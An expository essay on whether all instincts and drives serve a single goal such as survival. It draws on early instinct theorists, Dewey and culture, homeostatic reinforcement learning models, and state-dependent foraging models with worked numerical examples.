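# Instincts, survival and the choice of goals

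## The proposal that all instincts serve one goal

People and other animals eat when hungry, run when frightened and look for mates without having to be taught to want these things. A recurring proposal is that all instincts serve a single goal, usually survival. If so, that goal might also guide an agent in situations where its separate instincts give no guidance. The proposal belongs partly to psychology and biology, which study why animals have their instincts, and partly to ethics, the study of what is worth pursuing.

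An example shows why someone would want such a goal. A woman has eaten and slept well, lives in a safe town, and has enough money to take a year off work. She could restore an old boat, learn Portuguese, keep a sick neighbour company, or do very little. She will get hungry and tired whichever she picks, and neither feeling helps her choose between the boat and the language. Other instincts may help slightly, since many lists of human instincts include curiosity and a liking for company. But learning Portuguese would probably satisfy her curiosity about as well as restoring the boat. If all these instincts serve survival, perhaps she can stop consulting them one by one and ask which option would best serve survival.

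### Instincts, drives and ends

An *instinct* is an unlearned tendency to respond to certain situations in certain ways. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James wrote that instinct is usually defined as the ability to act in a way that produces certain ends, without foreseeing those ends or having learned how to act that way. His example was a cat, which chases mice and retreats from dogs because its nervous system responds to them in those ways, and which needs no idea of life, death or self to do so.

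A *drive* is an internal state, such as hunger, that pushes an agent towards a kind of behaviour until some condition holds. William McDougall, one of the main early theorists of instinct, noted in *An Introduction to Social Psychology* (1908) that some instincts are active only during a temporary bodily state, and gave hunger as his example. So the tendency to seize food is different from the hunger that activates it. Many drives also have a *set point*, the value of a bodily variable that the drive works to restore, such as a human body temperature near 37 °C. A chilled person shivers and looks for a coat, and the drive stops once she is warm again.

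A *final end* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental end* is something she pursues as a means to a further end. If a man takes a bus to the dentist to get rid of a toothache, the bus ride and the appointment are instrumental ends. Being free of the toothache is a final end if he wants it for no further reason. A *unifying goal* would be a single goal from which all of an agent's drives follow.

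### Three claims in one sentence

"Everything we do is for survival" sounds like one claim, but the word "for" does several jobs in English. The heart is for pumping blood, a woman goes out for milk, and a soldier may think that his country is worth dying for. The sentence about survival can accordingly mean any of the following:

- **The explanatory claim:** drives exist because they promoted survival in the past.
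- **The motivational claim:** the agent wants survival, and wants other things for its sake.
- **The normative claim:** the agent ought to pursue survival.

Hunger shows that these claims are independent. If people feel hunger because ancestors who felt it ate in time and lived, the explanatory claim is true of hunger. It doesn't follow that a man at dinner is thinking about staying alive. James was sure that he isn't, and that he eats because the food tastes good and makes him want more. Nor does it follow that he should always eat when eating would prolong his life. In a famine, a father may do better to give his share to his daughter, and the explanation of why he feels hunger would still be true.

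A sailor adrift in a lifeboat is too seasick to have any appetite, but he forces down biscuit solely to stay alive. The motivational claim is true of him, yet he ought not to eat the biscuit, because it is the last of a ration that belongs to the whole crew. The claim is false of a convalescent who has stopped eating and no longer cares whether she lives, but it may still be true that she ought to eat in order to live. Neither case depends on where hunger came from. Even if hunger had entered the species as a side effect of some other trait and had never kept anybody alive, the sailor would still have his motive and the convalescent would still have her reason to eat.

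Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the others. Biologists can support the explanatory claim by studying how a drive arose. The motivational claim requires evidence of what the agent wants, and the normative claim requires an argument about what is worth wanting. Only the last two could help the woman with her free year, and the motivational claim could help her only by identifying an aim she already has.

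### Why one goal appealed

Part of the appeal is economy. A theorist who can derive hunger, fear and parental care from one principle has less to explain than a theorist who must take each as a separate fact. Darwin's theory of natural selection, published in 1859, made a derivation of this kind look possible, because it offered a process by which useful tendencies could accumulate without anybody intending them. (What selection favours is *fitness*, an organism's expected success in passing on its genes, and survival serves fitness without being the same thing.)

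A single goal would also provide a common measure for comparing instincts that conflict. When a bear is near some berries, hunger pushes an animal towards the berries and fear pushes it away, and there is no obvious way to weigh hunger against fear. If both instincts serve survival, the risk of starving can be compared with the risk of being mauled. The same measure might also apply to goals such as building a boat or learning a language.

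The way people ordinarily talk about animals encourages the idea. James complained that people commonly name an animal's tendencies after the purpose they serve, and then say that the animal has "an instinct of self-preservation", as though it were obeying an abstract idea that it could hardly have formed. He thought naturalists could group reactions under such headings for convenience, as long as they remembered that a particular sight or smell triggers each reaction. Many of his successors used the headings without keeping this in mind.

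### The lists of instincts and their critics

James argued that human beings have more instincts than other animals, and psychologists after him began to list them. McDougall held that instincts drive all thought and action. He defined an instinct more strictly than most, as an inherited disposition to notice objects of a certain class, to feel a particular emotion on perceiving them, and to act towards them in a particular way, or at least feel an impulse to. He also complained that other writers used the word to hide their ignorance, and quoted a medical writer who held that a drunkard fed on fruit would "become instinctively a teetotaler".

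The lists of instincts varied widely in length. In *Are Instincts Data or Hypotheses?* (1921), the sociologist Ellsworth Faris counted about 32 instincts in James, some 15 in McDougall and 40 or more in the psychologist Edward Thorndike, but only four in one wartime book and two in a psychology of religion. The lowest counts came from writers who proposed one unifying goal. Faris observed that Freud, Jung, Le Bon and Kropotkin had each reduced human nature to a single principle, but that they disagreed on what it was.

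Luther Lee Bernard, in *Instinct* (1924), made the largest count. He and his helpers collected 14,046 uses of "instinct" and related words from the works of 412 authors, which he sorted into 5,759 types. Of these, 1,594 were supposedly specific instincts, including an English instinct to make Sunday gloomy and an instinct to avoid eating the apples from one's own orchard. The number kept growing as he read, and he remarked that the industry of collecting instincts seemed to have "no law of diminishing returns". Bernard chose books largely at random from his own and his friends' reading, took in some novels and newspapers, and counted near-synonyms separately, so his totals measure how people used the word, not how many instincts any psychologist believed in. Self-preservation, together with maintenance, protection and security, accounted for 152 of the specific cases, while sex, under that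 name, accounted for 539. A reader of this literature would not have concluded that survival was the goal behind all the others.

The plainest objection to the lists, apart from their length, is that their explanations are circular. EBSCO's *Instinct theory*, a modern reference article, gives the example of a man who argues a lot. An observer infers from his arguing that he has an instinct of argumentativeness, then uses that instinct to explain the arguing, which only gives the behavior a name.

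Jacob Robert Kantor, in *The Problem of Instincts and Its Relation to Social Psychology* (1923), pressed a version of this complaint against an example of McDougall's own. McDougall puts a young white rat back in its cage, and the mother seizes it in her mouth and drags it to the back. A bystander thinks she will eat it. McDougall says no, it is the maternal instinct. If she does eat it, he will say that the food-seeking instinct was at work. Kantor objected that a theorist who can change the name whenever the outcome changes has explained neither outcome. This seems to me-

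rit a qualification, because McDougall named the maternal instinct before he knew the outcome, and conceded that a devoured pup would prove him mistaken. A name given in advance is a prediction that can fail. A name given afterwards is only a label.

Kantor's complaint applies more strongly to survival than to the maternal instinct. A theorist who never states whose survival he means can say that a mother's act serves survival whether she carries her pup to safety, which helps her line survive, or eats it, which helps her survive. McDougall thought that instinctive behaviour promotes the welfare of the individual or its community, or the perpetuation of the species, and these can conflict, as they do in the cage. Here "survival" means the continued life of the individual agent unless otherwise stated.

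Knight Dunlap objected to the very idea of a unifying goal. In *Are There Any Instincts?*, a paper he read to the American Psychological Association in December 1919, he accepted that animals have unlearned responses, such as an infant's sucking, which a physiologist can identify by its stimulus and its movements. But he objected to grouping responses by their results, so that whatever gets an animal away from danger belongs to an "instinct of flight". He compared such groupings to a filing system, which may have two headings or a thousand depending on what the clerk wants it for. Problems arise when someone mistakes the headings for parts of the mind. One writer, for example, had assumed a pugnacious instinct and inferred from it that war would always be necessary.

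Being able to classify all of an agent's behaviour under one goal is very weak evidence that one goal produced it. Dunlap pointed out that a primitive man uses the same activities to chase a deer and to pursue a mate, and that everything an animal can do plays some part, at some time, in reproduction. The Freudians had concluded that sex is the only instinct in the animal world. The same reasoning would support the conclusion that survival is the only instinct, since nearly everything an animal can do must at some time help to keep it alive. The same responses could all be classified under sex and again under survival.

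An appeal to the evolutionary past can do better, but not just by telling a story. Faris illustrated this with his six-month-old child, who liked to put his toes in his mouth. He suggested that perhaps cave-dwelling ancestors dropped food on the floor all winter and trod in it, and in times of famine those who could eat from their own feet survived. The story fits the behaviour, but no evidence supports it.

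When behaviourism, the school that confined psychology to observable behaviour, became dominant in the 1920s, psychologists replaced instincts with needs, drives and motives. As EBSCO remarks, the new vocabulary did not remove the behaviour that the old word had labelled. It did not automatically remove the circularity either, since "He argues because he has a drive to argue" is as circular as the same explanation with "instinct". Hunger avoids this problem, because an experimenter can establish that an animal has gone without food for a day before seeing whether it eats. The objection to the lists therefore does not apply to drives identifiable separately from the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

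### Underdetermination

Suppose somebody answers all these objections and shows that survival is the goal behind the drives, and the woman with the free year accepts it as her own goal. She may still be stuck, and it matters what kind of difficulty she is in.

A person might not know which act serves her goal. Suppose a forager holds two mushrooms, one nourishing and the other deadly, and cannot tell them apart. Her goal settles which one to eat, but she lacks a fact that a good field guide would provide.

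An agent's goals can conflict. Suppose she wants some berries but also wants to keep away from a bear. She can't work out from a complete description of the berries and the bear how much danger she should accept to relieve her hunger. James thought that the higher animals hesitate for this sort of reason, because they have contrary impulses towards the same object, such as curiosity and timidity, and small differences in the situation determine which one they follow. To resolve the conflict, an agent needs a ranking of her goals or a rate of exchange between them. A unifying goal of survival is most useful here, because it turns the conflict into a factual question about which act gives her the better chance of staying alive.

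*Underdetermination* occurs when several incompatible courses of action serve a goal equally well. Suppose an agent can follow course A or course B but not both, the two serve her goal equally well, and no other option serves it better. Her goal then does not determine which of them she should choose. More facts will not help, since she may already know everything relevant, including that A and B are tied. A rate of exchange between goals will not help either, because she has only one goal.

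If the woman is as likely to stay alive after a year of Portuguese as after a year on the boat, the goal of survival doesn't settle her choice. She may be wrong about the chances, since boats sink, and even a small added risk of drowning would make Portuguese the better choice for survival. But the shop also has an Italian grammar, and studying Italian is presumably just as safe, so the goal of survival gives her no reason to choose one language over the other.

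## What a drive settles and what it leaves open

A unifying goal is useful only where the separate drives leave a choice open, and those drives settle many choices on their own. A man who hasn't eaten since yesterday morning looks for food without deliberating, keeps looking until he finds some, and stops eating when he is full.

### A drive as a control loop

A drive of this kind works much like a thermostat. When a swimmer stays too long in a cold lake, her nervous system detects the *deviation*, the difference between her core temperature and its set point, and she swims to shore. Her urge to warm up weakens as the deviation shrinks. The drive determines when she starts to act, what kind of result she needs, and when she has done enough.

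The American psychologist Clark Hull built a theory of learning on this loop in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). His *drive-reduction* theory holds that an animal repeats an act because the act has reduced a drive. A hungry rat that presses a lever and gets a pellet will press the lever again because the pellet made it less hungry. Keramati and Gutkin recount in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014) that this became the dominant theory of motivation in psychology in the 1940s and 1950s, but that it couldn't explain some findings.

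Food injected into a vein lowers an animal's need for food without rewarding the animal. McFarland found something similar with water in 1969. He taught thirsty animals to peck a green key for a drink, then disabled the green key and introduced a yellow one. The yellow key delivered water to the mouth for one group, and these animals soon switched to it. It delivered the same amount of water through a tube into the stomach for the other group, and they never switched to it, though water relieves thirst by either route.

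Hull's theory also had trouble explaining the appeal of money, which reduces no drive by itself, and the behavior of animals that act before any deviation has occurred. Mansfield and Cunningham (1980) gave rats a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, and gave the same signal before each injection. On the first day the rats' temperature fell markedly. Over eight days the fall gradually disappeared, because the rats had learned to warm themselves at the signal. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal, which would not have happened if the rats only corrected deviations already present.

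### Drive as a distance

Keramati and Gutkin keep Hull's idea that reward comes from reducing a drive, and combine it with *reinforcement learning*, a family of mathematical methods by which an agent uses rewards to learn which actions to choose. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023), which applies their model to the appetite for salt, criticizes most reinforcement learning theories for not explaining where the basic rewards come from.

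The model represents the state of the body as a point in a space that has one dimension for each variable the body regulates, such as glucose level or temperature. The set points mark another point in the same space. Drive is the distance between the two:

D = (|s₁ − x₁|ⁿ + |s₂ − x₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here x₁ is the present value of one variable and s₁ is its set point, x₂ and s₂ are the corresponding values for a second variable, and so on. The *reward* of an outcome is the amount by which it lowers D, so a meal that takes D from 25 to 10 has a reward of 15. An outcome that raises D is a punishment. If m and n are both 2, D is ordinary straight-line distance, but the theory doesn't require those values. The set points are free parameters, as are m and n, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution fixes them. They choose values with n greater than m and m greater than 1, because these reproduce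 several facts about how animals behave.

The model handles Hull's difficult cases by letting the agent estimate and learn. An animal can't wait for digestion to find out what a mouthful has done for it, so it estimates the effect from taste and smell. It estimates zero effect for water that bypasses the mouth, which is why the animals with stomach tubes ignored the yellow key. Money gains value as the agent learns what it leads to. The rats that warm themselves early accept a small deviation now to avoid a larger one later.

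Keramati and Gutkin simulated experiments whose results they already knew, which supports their model less than a successful prediction would. They also make predictions. For example, if each lever press suddenly delivers an eighth of what it used to, their model predicts a short burst of pressing, whereas older feedback models predict a direct change to a new steady rate.

They also prove that an agent that discounts future rewards and seeks the most reward will keep its body as stable as it can on the way to its set points. Suppose two routes take an agent from a drive of 25 to a drive of zero in two steps. On the smooth route the drive goes 25, 10, 0, so the rewards are 15 and 10. On the rough route it goes 25, 40, 0, so the rewards are −15 and 40. Without discounting, both routes total 25, even if the rough one nearly kills the agent. If a reward one step later counts for only 0.9 of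 its size, the smooth route totals 15 + 9 = 24 and the rough one −15 + 36 = 21. In general, among routes that end at the set points, the one with the most discounted reward also has the smallest discounted total of drive.

### Hunger against thirst

Consider a hiker who is both hungry and thirsty. Her hunger deficit h is 4 and her thirst deficit t is 3, in whatever units her body uses. Her drive is

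D = w₁h² + w₂t²

where w₁ and w₂ are weights that say how much each deficit matters. This is Keramati and Gutkin's formula with n = 2 and m = 1, except that their version has no weights.

If we consider hunger alone and set w₁ to 1, the first unit of food takes h² from 16 to 9, a reward of 7. The next three units bring rewards of 5, 3 and 1. A fifth unit would push her past the set point and bring a reward of −1, because the formula treats an excess like a deficit. Hunger therefore determines when she stops eating as well as when she starts.

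It can also guide her under risk. Suppose one berry patch always yields two units of food, while another yields four units half the time and nothing otherwise. Both yield the same amount on average, but the reliable patch lowers her drive from 16 to 4, a reward of 12, while the risky one gives a reward of 16 half the time, which averages 8. The agent in one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations learned to prefer the safer of two places for the same reason.

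Suppose thirst counts again, and she has time before dark to reach a hut with food or a spring, but not both. Eating would cut h by 3, and drinking would cut t by 3. With both weights at 1, her drive begins at 16 + 9 = 25. Eating takes it to 1 + 9 = 10, for a reward of 15. Drinking takes it to 16 + 0 = 16, for a reward of only 9, so she should eat.

If thirst counts double (w₂ = 2), her drive starts at 16 + 18 = 34. Eating lowers it to 1 + 18 = 19, and the reward is still 15. Drinking lowers it to 16, for a reward of 18, so she should drink. Drinking is the better choice whenever w₂ is more than five thirds of w₁, but neither her deficits nor the contents of the hut and the spring determine whether the weights meet that condition.

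The shape of the formula matters too:

| Formula for drive | Reward from eating | Reward from drinking | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| h² + t² | 15 | 9 | Eat |
| h² + 2t² | 15 | 18 | Drink |
| h + t | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| √(h⁴ + t⁴) | 9.3 | 2.4 | Eat |

The last row has n = 4 and m = 2, which fits Keramati and Gutkin's preferred range. With these values, the two drives interact. If the hiker weren't thirsty at all, the same meal would have a reward of 15, so her thirst has made food less rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin want this result because animals behave that way. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus.

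Finally, suppose she has eaten and drunk her fill, so that h and t are both zero. Her drive is then zero, and any act that leaves it at zero has a reward of zero. Whittling a stick, singing and counting the beams in the roof of the hut therefore rank equally as far as hunger and thirst are concerned.

### The means, the weights and the quiet hours

The hiker's drives leave three things open, and each would need a different remedy.

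One thing a drive leaves open is the means of satisfying it. Hunger makes the hiker look for food but gives her no information about where to find it. Keramati and Gutkin criticize older feedback models for going no further than a simple corrective act like "go eat", which is little help in a complicated world. She can learn much of what she needs, such as which huts have food and which berries made her ill last time. But even when she knows everything relevant, some options may tie. In the model, the reward of a meal depends only on its effect on her body, so if bread and rice have the same effect, hunger gives her no reason to choose one over the other.

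Taste can break such a tie, though not always in her body's interest. To model very palatable food, rich in fat, sugar or salt, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus to its reward that doesn't depend on need. Their simulated agents started 50 units below the set point. Those given ordinary food settled at the set point, while those given palatable food of equal nutritional content settled above it. Agents given both kinds preferred the palatable one. Something other than a drive therefore determined which food they ate, and it also made them overeat.

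Drives also leave open how much weight each should get against the others. Keramati and Gutkin's formula has no explicit weights, but the choice of units has the same effect. If the hiker's thirst is measured in units half as large, her deficit of 3 becomes 6. She is exactly as thirsty as before, but the formula now gives drinking a reward of 36 against 15 for eating. Measuring how much water and glucose her body lacks isn't enough to fix the weights, because somebody still has to say how many units of one deficit are as bad as one unit of the other. If both drives exist for the sake of survival, the risk of death might supply that rate.

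An alternative is to stop adding the deficits together. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept that a fixed drive function merges several drives into one number. But they argue that a drive is more like a minimum standard to meet than a quantity to maximise, because the body's variables have lethal limits. The hiker might need to keep both h and t below 5 and not care about their exact values below that.

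On this view, she can sometimes choose without a rate of exchange between thirst and hunger. If thirst will kill her tonight and hunger won't, she should drink. But if the limit for each is 5, and her deficits of 4 and 3 will both stay below it until morning, she has no reason to prefer the hut to the spring. Minimum standards remove some conflicts between drives by making more acts acceptable.

Under standards of this kind, the best policy can even be to choose at random. Hamidi and Deacon give the example of gathering food while keeping risk within a survival budget. Suppose foraging carries a 2 per cent risk of death each day, staying at home carries none, and the agent may accept an average of 1 per cent. If she wants as much food as the budget allows and has no other options, she should forage with a probability of one half each day. No scheme that gives each act a reward and maximises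 the average can rank that mixture above both foraging and staying at home. The policy still doesn't tell her whether to go out today, so she has to decide by chance, such as by tossing a coin.

The remaining gap, and the one that troubles the woman with the free year, is what to do when no drive is pressing. Keramati and Gutkin say their theory applies only to rewards with a corresponding regulatory system in the body, and they call extending it to social rewards and novelty a key challenge. The theory therefore doesn't cover most of what people call projects.

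If her food and safety are assured either way, the formula favours lying on the sofa over restoring a boat, because the work would leave her more tired and hungry. That is worse than no answer, since few people would accept it as advice on how to spend a year, and bored people would rarely follow it for long.

Boredom might be a sign that the list of drives is too short. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, distinguish rewards that depend on something in the outside world, such as food, from rewards that depend on the agent's own history and its picture of the world, such as satisfying curiosity. An agent can be curious anywhere, so curiosity gives the hiker something to do even when she is well fed and sheltered in a hut. But curiosity has no target like a body temperature of 37 °C, so it is less clear when she has done enough. It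 also doesn't obviously determine what she should be curious about.

### Whether habit and culture fill the gaps

Perhaps human instincts leave so much open because they are vague, and people fill the gaps with what they learn from one another. The American philosopher John Dewey defended a view like this in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922). In *Can Sociology and Social Psychology Dispense with Instincts?* (1924), McDougall, who opposed this view, called Dewey's book the most important and influential of the recent attacks on instinct.

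Dewey accepted that people have unlearned impulses, but he thought these impulses have little meaning until other people respond to them. A tiger's anger serves attack and defence, whereas a baby's anger, on his account, is at first "as meaningless as a gust of wind on a mudpuddle". A baby left alone would survive only a few hours. Depending on how adults with established habits respond to the outburst, it becomes in time sullenness, irritation, a desire for revenge, or indignation.

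He thought the same of the other supposedly simple instincts. A child who loses his temper with bigger playmates gets hurt, while one who loses it with smaller playmates gets his own way, and Dewey concluded that they do not feel a single force called anger. Fear of the dark, fear of the dentist and fear of humiliation share some bodily movements, such as shrinking back, but people act on them differently. He wrote that a new fear arose when aircraft began dropping bombs. He thought that even hunger was a purely natural impulse only in a starving man, and that everyone else's hunger varies with the company and the occasion.

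An impulse can also end in different ways, and Dewey described three. A man's anger may explode at whoever is nearest. It may become part of a settled conviction that some injustice needs remedying, and keep him working at the remedy for years. Or he may suppress it, in which case Dewey expected it to come out somewhere else. So an observer who knows that a man is angry, and at whom, still can't infer what he'll do.

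Dewey's main evidence was the variety of human customs. He believed that people everywhere have practically the same instincts, yet these have produced human sacrifice in Peru and the tenderness of St Francis, pirates and philanthropists, rule by divine right and rule by parliament. Shared instincts can't explain these differences by themselves, so something acquired must help explain them.

This argument shows less than it seems to. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, gave the standard reply in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992). They imagined replacing everyone on Earth with identical jukeboxes, each built to select a song according to its location and the date. Jukeboxes in Rio and Beijing would play different songs, and the songs would change over time, which would look much like local culture to an observer. But the jukeboxes would have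 learned nothing from each other, and their mechanism would be precise. The same very specific instincts can therefore produce different behaviour in different surroundings.

The reply doesn't work equally well for every custom. A child born in Lisbon and raised in Rome speaks Italian because of the people who raised her, not because of the latitude. Tooby and Cosmides can accept this, since they don't deny that people learn from each other. An inborn ability to learn languages may be highly specialised and still leave open which language a child will speak. Dewey needs only the claim that culture can determine an instinct's object, which can be true even when the instinct is specific in how it works.

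The German philosopher Arnold Gehlen went further than Dewey in *Der Mensch* (1940). He held that humans lack the specialised organs and dependable instincts that fit other animals to their surroundings, and that they have more impulse than their immediate needs can use up. Without external order, they would have to decide everything afresh. Habits and institutions spare them this by settling in advance when to eat, whom to marry and what counts as a day's work.

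The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz, in *The Impact of the Concept of Culture on the Concept of Man*, described people as "incomplete or unfinished animals" who complete themselves through particular cultures, such as the Javanese or the Italian. A beaver can build a dam using mostly information in its genes, which the right surroundings trigger, but people need to learn how from other people.

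Hunger makes people eat, but Geertz's account of eating shows how culture can shape what they eat and how. Human beings, he wrote in a passage quoted by the blog Cultural Studies Now in its *Summary* (2023) of the essay, like particular dishes prepared in a particular way and observe strict table manners. His examples were Javanese, and he thought that even some of the feelings involved, such as a distinctive kind of patience, were hard to translate.

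Geertz also had a reason to distrust the simplicity that makes a unifying goal attractive. He began the essay with a remark by the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss that scientific explanation replaces one complexity with a more intelligible one rather than reducing the complex to the simple. Geertz added that in the study of human beings it often replaces simple pictures with complex ones. This warning doesn't show that one goal can't explain the drives, but it weakens the presumption in favour of having only one.

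Culture can help with all three gaps. It supplies means, as at the Javanese table. It supplies something like weights, as when a Muslim in Ramadan ranks the fast above his hunger until sunset. It also fills quiet hours with festivals, visits and games. Dewey thought this last role indispensable because, even under the best working conditions, work can't use up every impulse that demands an outlet, and play and art have to take up the rest. If he is right, a well-fed person is moved to act even without a new deficit, and the woman with the free year has plenty of energy to put into a boat or a language but lacks a reason to choose one of them.

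Culture may not give her that reason. Her town has a boatyard and an evening class in Portuguese, and her neighbours would approve if she chose either, or if she sat with the sick man next door. She has inherited a set of respectable options, probably more than her great-grandmother had, but no ranking of them. If she did inherit a ranking, she could compare it with the one in the next country, as Dewey's own list of customs suggests, and ask which was better.

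### Whether more instincts would help

William James thought people had more instincts than other animals. He would have said that a psychologist who starts with hunger and thirst finds that people's drives leave a great deal open because he has left out most of the drives. The contents page of the *Principles* lists specific human instincts, including curiosity, constructiveness, sympathy, acquisitiveness, emulation, secretiveness, cleanliness and shame.

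Tooby and Cosmides revived this position in the late twentieth century. They cited James with approval and argued that people behave more flexibly than other animals because they have more instincts, not fewer. An agent with only a few general drives and a general ability to learn would face too many possible acts to try them all, and would probably die before finding the useful ones. Specialised mechanisms narrow the search. (Whether these mechanisms aim at anything, or are simply adaptations that used to promote fitness, is another matter.)

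Their best-known evidence concerns cheating. Cosmides gave people a rule and asked which of four cards they would have to turn over to find out whether anyone had broken it. Most people failed when the rule was about letters and numbers, but most succeeded when breaking it meant taking a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. She and Tooby inferred that people have a specialised ability to detect cheats. Dan Sperber and colleagues replied that the wording of the successful versions makes the right cards easier to notice. Even if Cosmides and Tooby are right, an ability to detect cheats does not settle what to do about them, much less what to do with a free year.

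James and Dewey disagree less than this division suggests. James also thought that habits inhibit instincts, so an animal that has responded to one object may later ignore others of the same kind, and that many instincts fade if nothing triggers them at the right age. So a habit can give an impulse its object on his account too. In *What Is An Instinct?* (1887), he wrote that whether to call blushing, sneezing or keeping time to music an instinct is merely a question of terminology. The number of instincts therefore depends partly on how one counts. The gaps depend instead on how much each tendency fixes and whether another tendency opposes it.

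Some instincts fix the means to a goal. James gives the example of a bird with an oil gland, who he says knows without being taught how to press out the oil and apply it to her feathers. She doesn't have to choose among ways of waterproofing herself. If people had an equally detailed instinct for feeding, they would have fewer decisions to make about meals. Adding detail to an existing instinct needn't create new conflict, because it adds no new aim.

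Adding a new aim is different. If we add curiosity to the drive of the woman with the free year, as a term c² with a deficit c = 2, learning Portuguese would bring c to zero, for a reward of 4, and lying on the sofa would bring no reward. She would then choose Portuguese over the sofa, but learning Italian would also have a reward of 4, so the two languages still tie.

Suppose she also has two of James's instincts, sympathy and constructiveness, each with a deficit of 2. She can remove the first deficit by looking after her neighbour and the second by restoring the boat. With equal weights, Portuguese, the neighbour and the boat all have a reward of 4. A little more weight on sympathy would give the neighbour the highest reward, and a little more on constructiveness would give it to the boat. She now has an instinct for each option, but she still can't choose between them until somebody supplies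 the weights.

The number of weights grows with the list of drives. Two drives need one rate of exchange, while the 32 or so instincts that Faris counted in James would need 31. Those instincts form 496 pairs that might conflict. Most pairs will rarely do so, but some will conflict often, such as sociability and shyness, which James lists under one heading and which pull in opposite directions at parties.

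McDougall hoped to show that complex emotions and impulses are compounds of a limited number of simple tendencies. If he was right, a short list of tendencies can explain a wide variety of behaviour. But to predict whether a child who is both curious and afraid will approach a strange dog or back away from it, the theorist still needs to know the relative strength of the curiosity and the fear.

One could instead add regulated variables until they account for every goal. Kelkar (2021), in *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents*, proposes building artificial agents in which emotions, habits and career goals are all variables with target states, like body temperature. Even a thought has a target state, which it reaches when the agent completes it. On this account, a person who fasts is regulating something other than her blood sugar. The approach is attractive because it treats hunger and a New Year's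 resolution as the same kind of thing, and what an agent does depends on their relative influence.

Kelkar's proposal is an outline for future work and has not been implemented. It may describe someone who already has goals quite well. Once the woman has decided to restore the boat, its unfinished state can be called a deviation that she works to reduce, but there is no such deviation before she decides. A theorist who infers a boat-restoring variable from her restoring the boat, and then uses the variable to explain the restoring, repeats the circular reasoning of explaining a man's arguing by his instinct of argumentativeness. Kelkar suggests that agents start with a few variables supplied by their builder and acquire new ones from experience. This would avoid the circularity if someone could specify in advance which variables a given experience produces, but it would still leave open how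 much influence each variable ought to have.

Adding one very general instinct, such as self-preservation, to govern the others doesn't help either. Dewey agreed that animals do many things that keep them alive, such as breathing, digesting, searching for food and defending themselves. If these acts didn't on the whole preserve life, the animals wouldn't be there to perform them. But he objected to turning that result into a separate force behind the acts. Someone who attributes a clam's behaviour and a dog's to self-preservation has still not said what either animal does. Likewise, if the hiker's "instinct of self-preservation" is only a name for her hunger and thirst together, it gives her no way to weigh one against the other, because it contains nothing that they don't.

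## How drives can be derived from survival and reproduction

To weigh one drive against another, a theorist has to start from a measure separate from the drives, such as an animal's chance of living until spring, and work out from it how strongly the animal should respond to each deficit and each danger. Since about 1980, biologists have built mathematical models that do this. The explanatory claim that drives exist because they promoted a single goal in the past takes its strongest form in these models.

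### A common currency

John McNamara and Alasdair Houston described the general method in *The Common Currency for Behavioral Decisions* (1986). They argued that anyone who explains behaviour by its evolutionary advantage needs a "common currency" for comparing the costs and benefits of different acts (quoted by the philosopher Spurrett). Their currency is expected future fitness. The theorist describes an animal by its *state*, which includes its energy reserves and may include other factors, such as its water and injuries. Each state has a value, roughly the number of offspring an animal in that state can expect to leave from then on if it always chooses the best available act. Biologists call this *reproductive value*. A dead animal leaves no more offspring, so death has a value of zero.

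The worth of an act depends on the states it may lead to. If an act leads to state x₁ with probability p₁, to state x₂ with probability p₂, and so on, its worth is the average value of those states, weighted by their probabilities. The value of being in state x at time t is the worth of the best act available there:

V(x, t) = max [p₁V(x₁, t + 1) + p₂V(x₂, t + 1) + …]

A seed's value to a bird is how much it increases the value of the bird's state, which may be a lot if the bird is starving and almost nothing if it is fat. A bird that grows hungrier as its reserves fall will tend to eat when food adds the most value, so selection should favour that kind of hunger. The same reasoning applies to thirst, and theorists can use it to calculate the weights that a drive formula leaves unspecified.

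Many small birds cannot breed in winter, so they can only gain fitness by living until spring. If all the survivors then have equal prospects of breeding, the act with the best chance of survival also has the highest expected fitness. The simplest models therefore use survival alone to measure fitness.

### Working backwards from dusk

In this formula, the value of a bird's state at noon depends on what the bird will do in the afternoon, which depends on the values of the states it will be in then. The calculation therefore starts at the end of the day, when there are no later choices to consider.

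Imagine a bird that needs 4 units of reserve at dusk to survive the night. A safe patch always adds 2 units. A risky patch adds 5 units half the time and nothing otherwise. (To keep the sums short, the bird burns no energy during the day.) With one visit left before dark, its chances are as follows:

| Reserves before the last visit | Chance of survival, safe patch | Chance of survival, risky patch | Better patch |
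|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Risky |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Risky |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Safe |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | Safe |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Tie |

With 1 unit, selection would favour a bird that took the risk, because the safe patch would leave it with 3 units and it would certainly die. With 2 units, selection would favour choosing the safe patch. With 4, the bird will survive the night whichever patch it visits.

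The better chance in each row is the value of that level of reserves when one visit remains, which is 0.5 for a bird with 0 or 1 unit and 1 for a bird with 2 or more. We can use these values to work out the best choice one visit earlier. Suppose the bird has 1 unit and two visits left. The safe patch would bring it to 3 units, which have a value of 1. The risky patch would leave it at 1 unit half the time, with a value of 0.5, and bring it to 6 units the other half, with a value of 1, for an average of 0.75. So with two visits left, the bird should choose the safe patch. The values for two remaining visits then give the choice with three remaining, and so on back to dawn. *Dynamic Optimization and Adaptive Management*, an online chapter on the method, explains that this order makes the work manageable because the theorist can treat each decision as if it were the last, having already worked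 out everything that comes after it.

The result differs from a rule of maximising average food intake. A bird following that rule would always choose the risky patch, which yields 2.5 units on average, over the safe one, which yields 2. The result also differs from a rule of gambling whenever reserves are low. A bird with 1 unit should gamble on its last visit but not on the one before, when two safe meals will still get it through the night. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) criticises other writers for assuming that a needy animal should always take risks.

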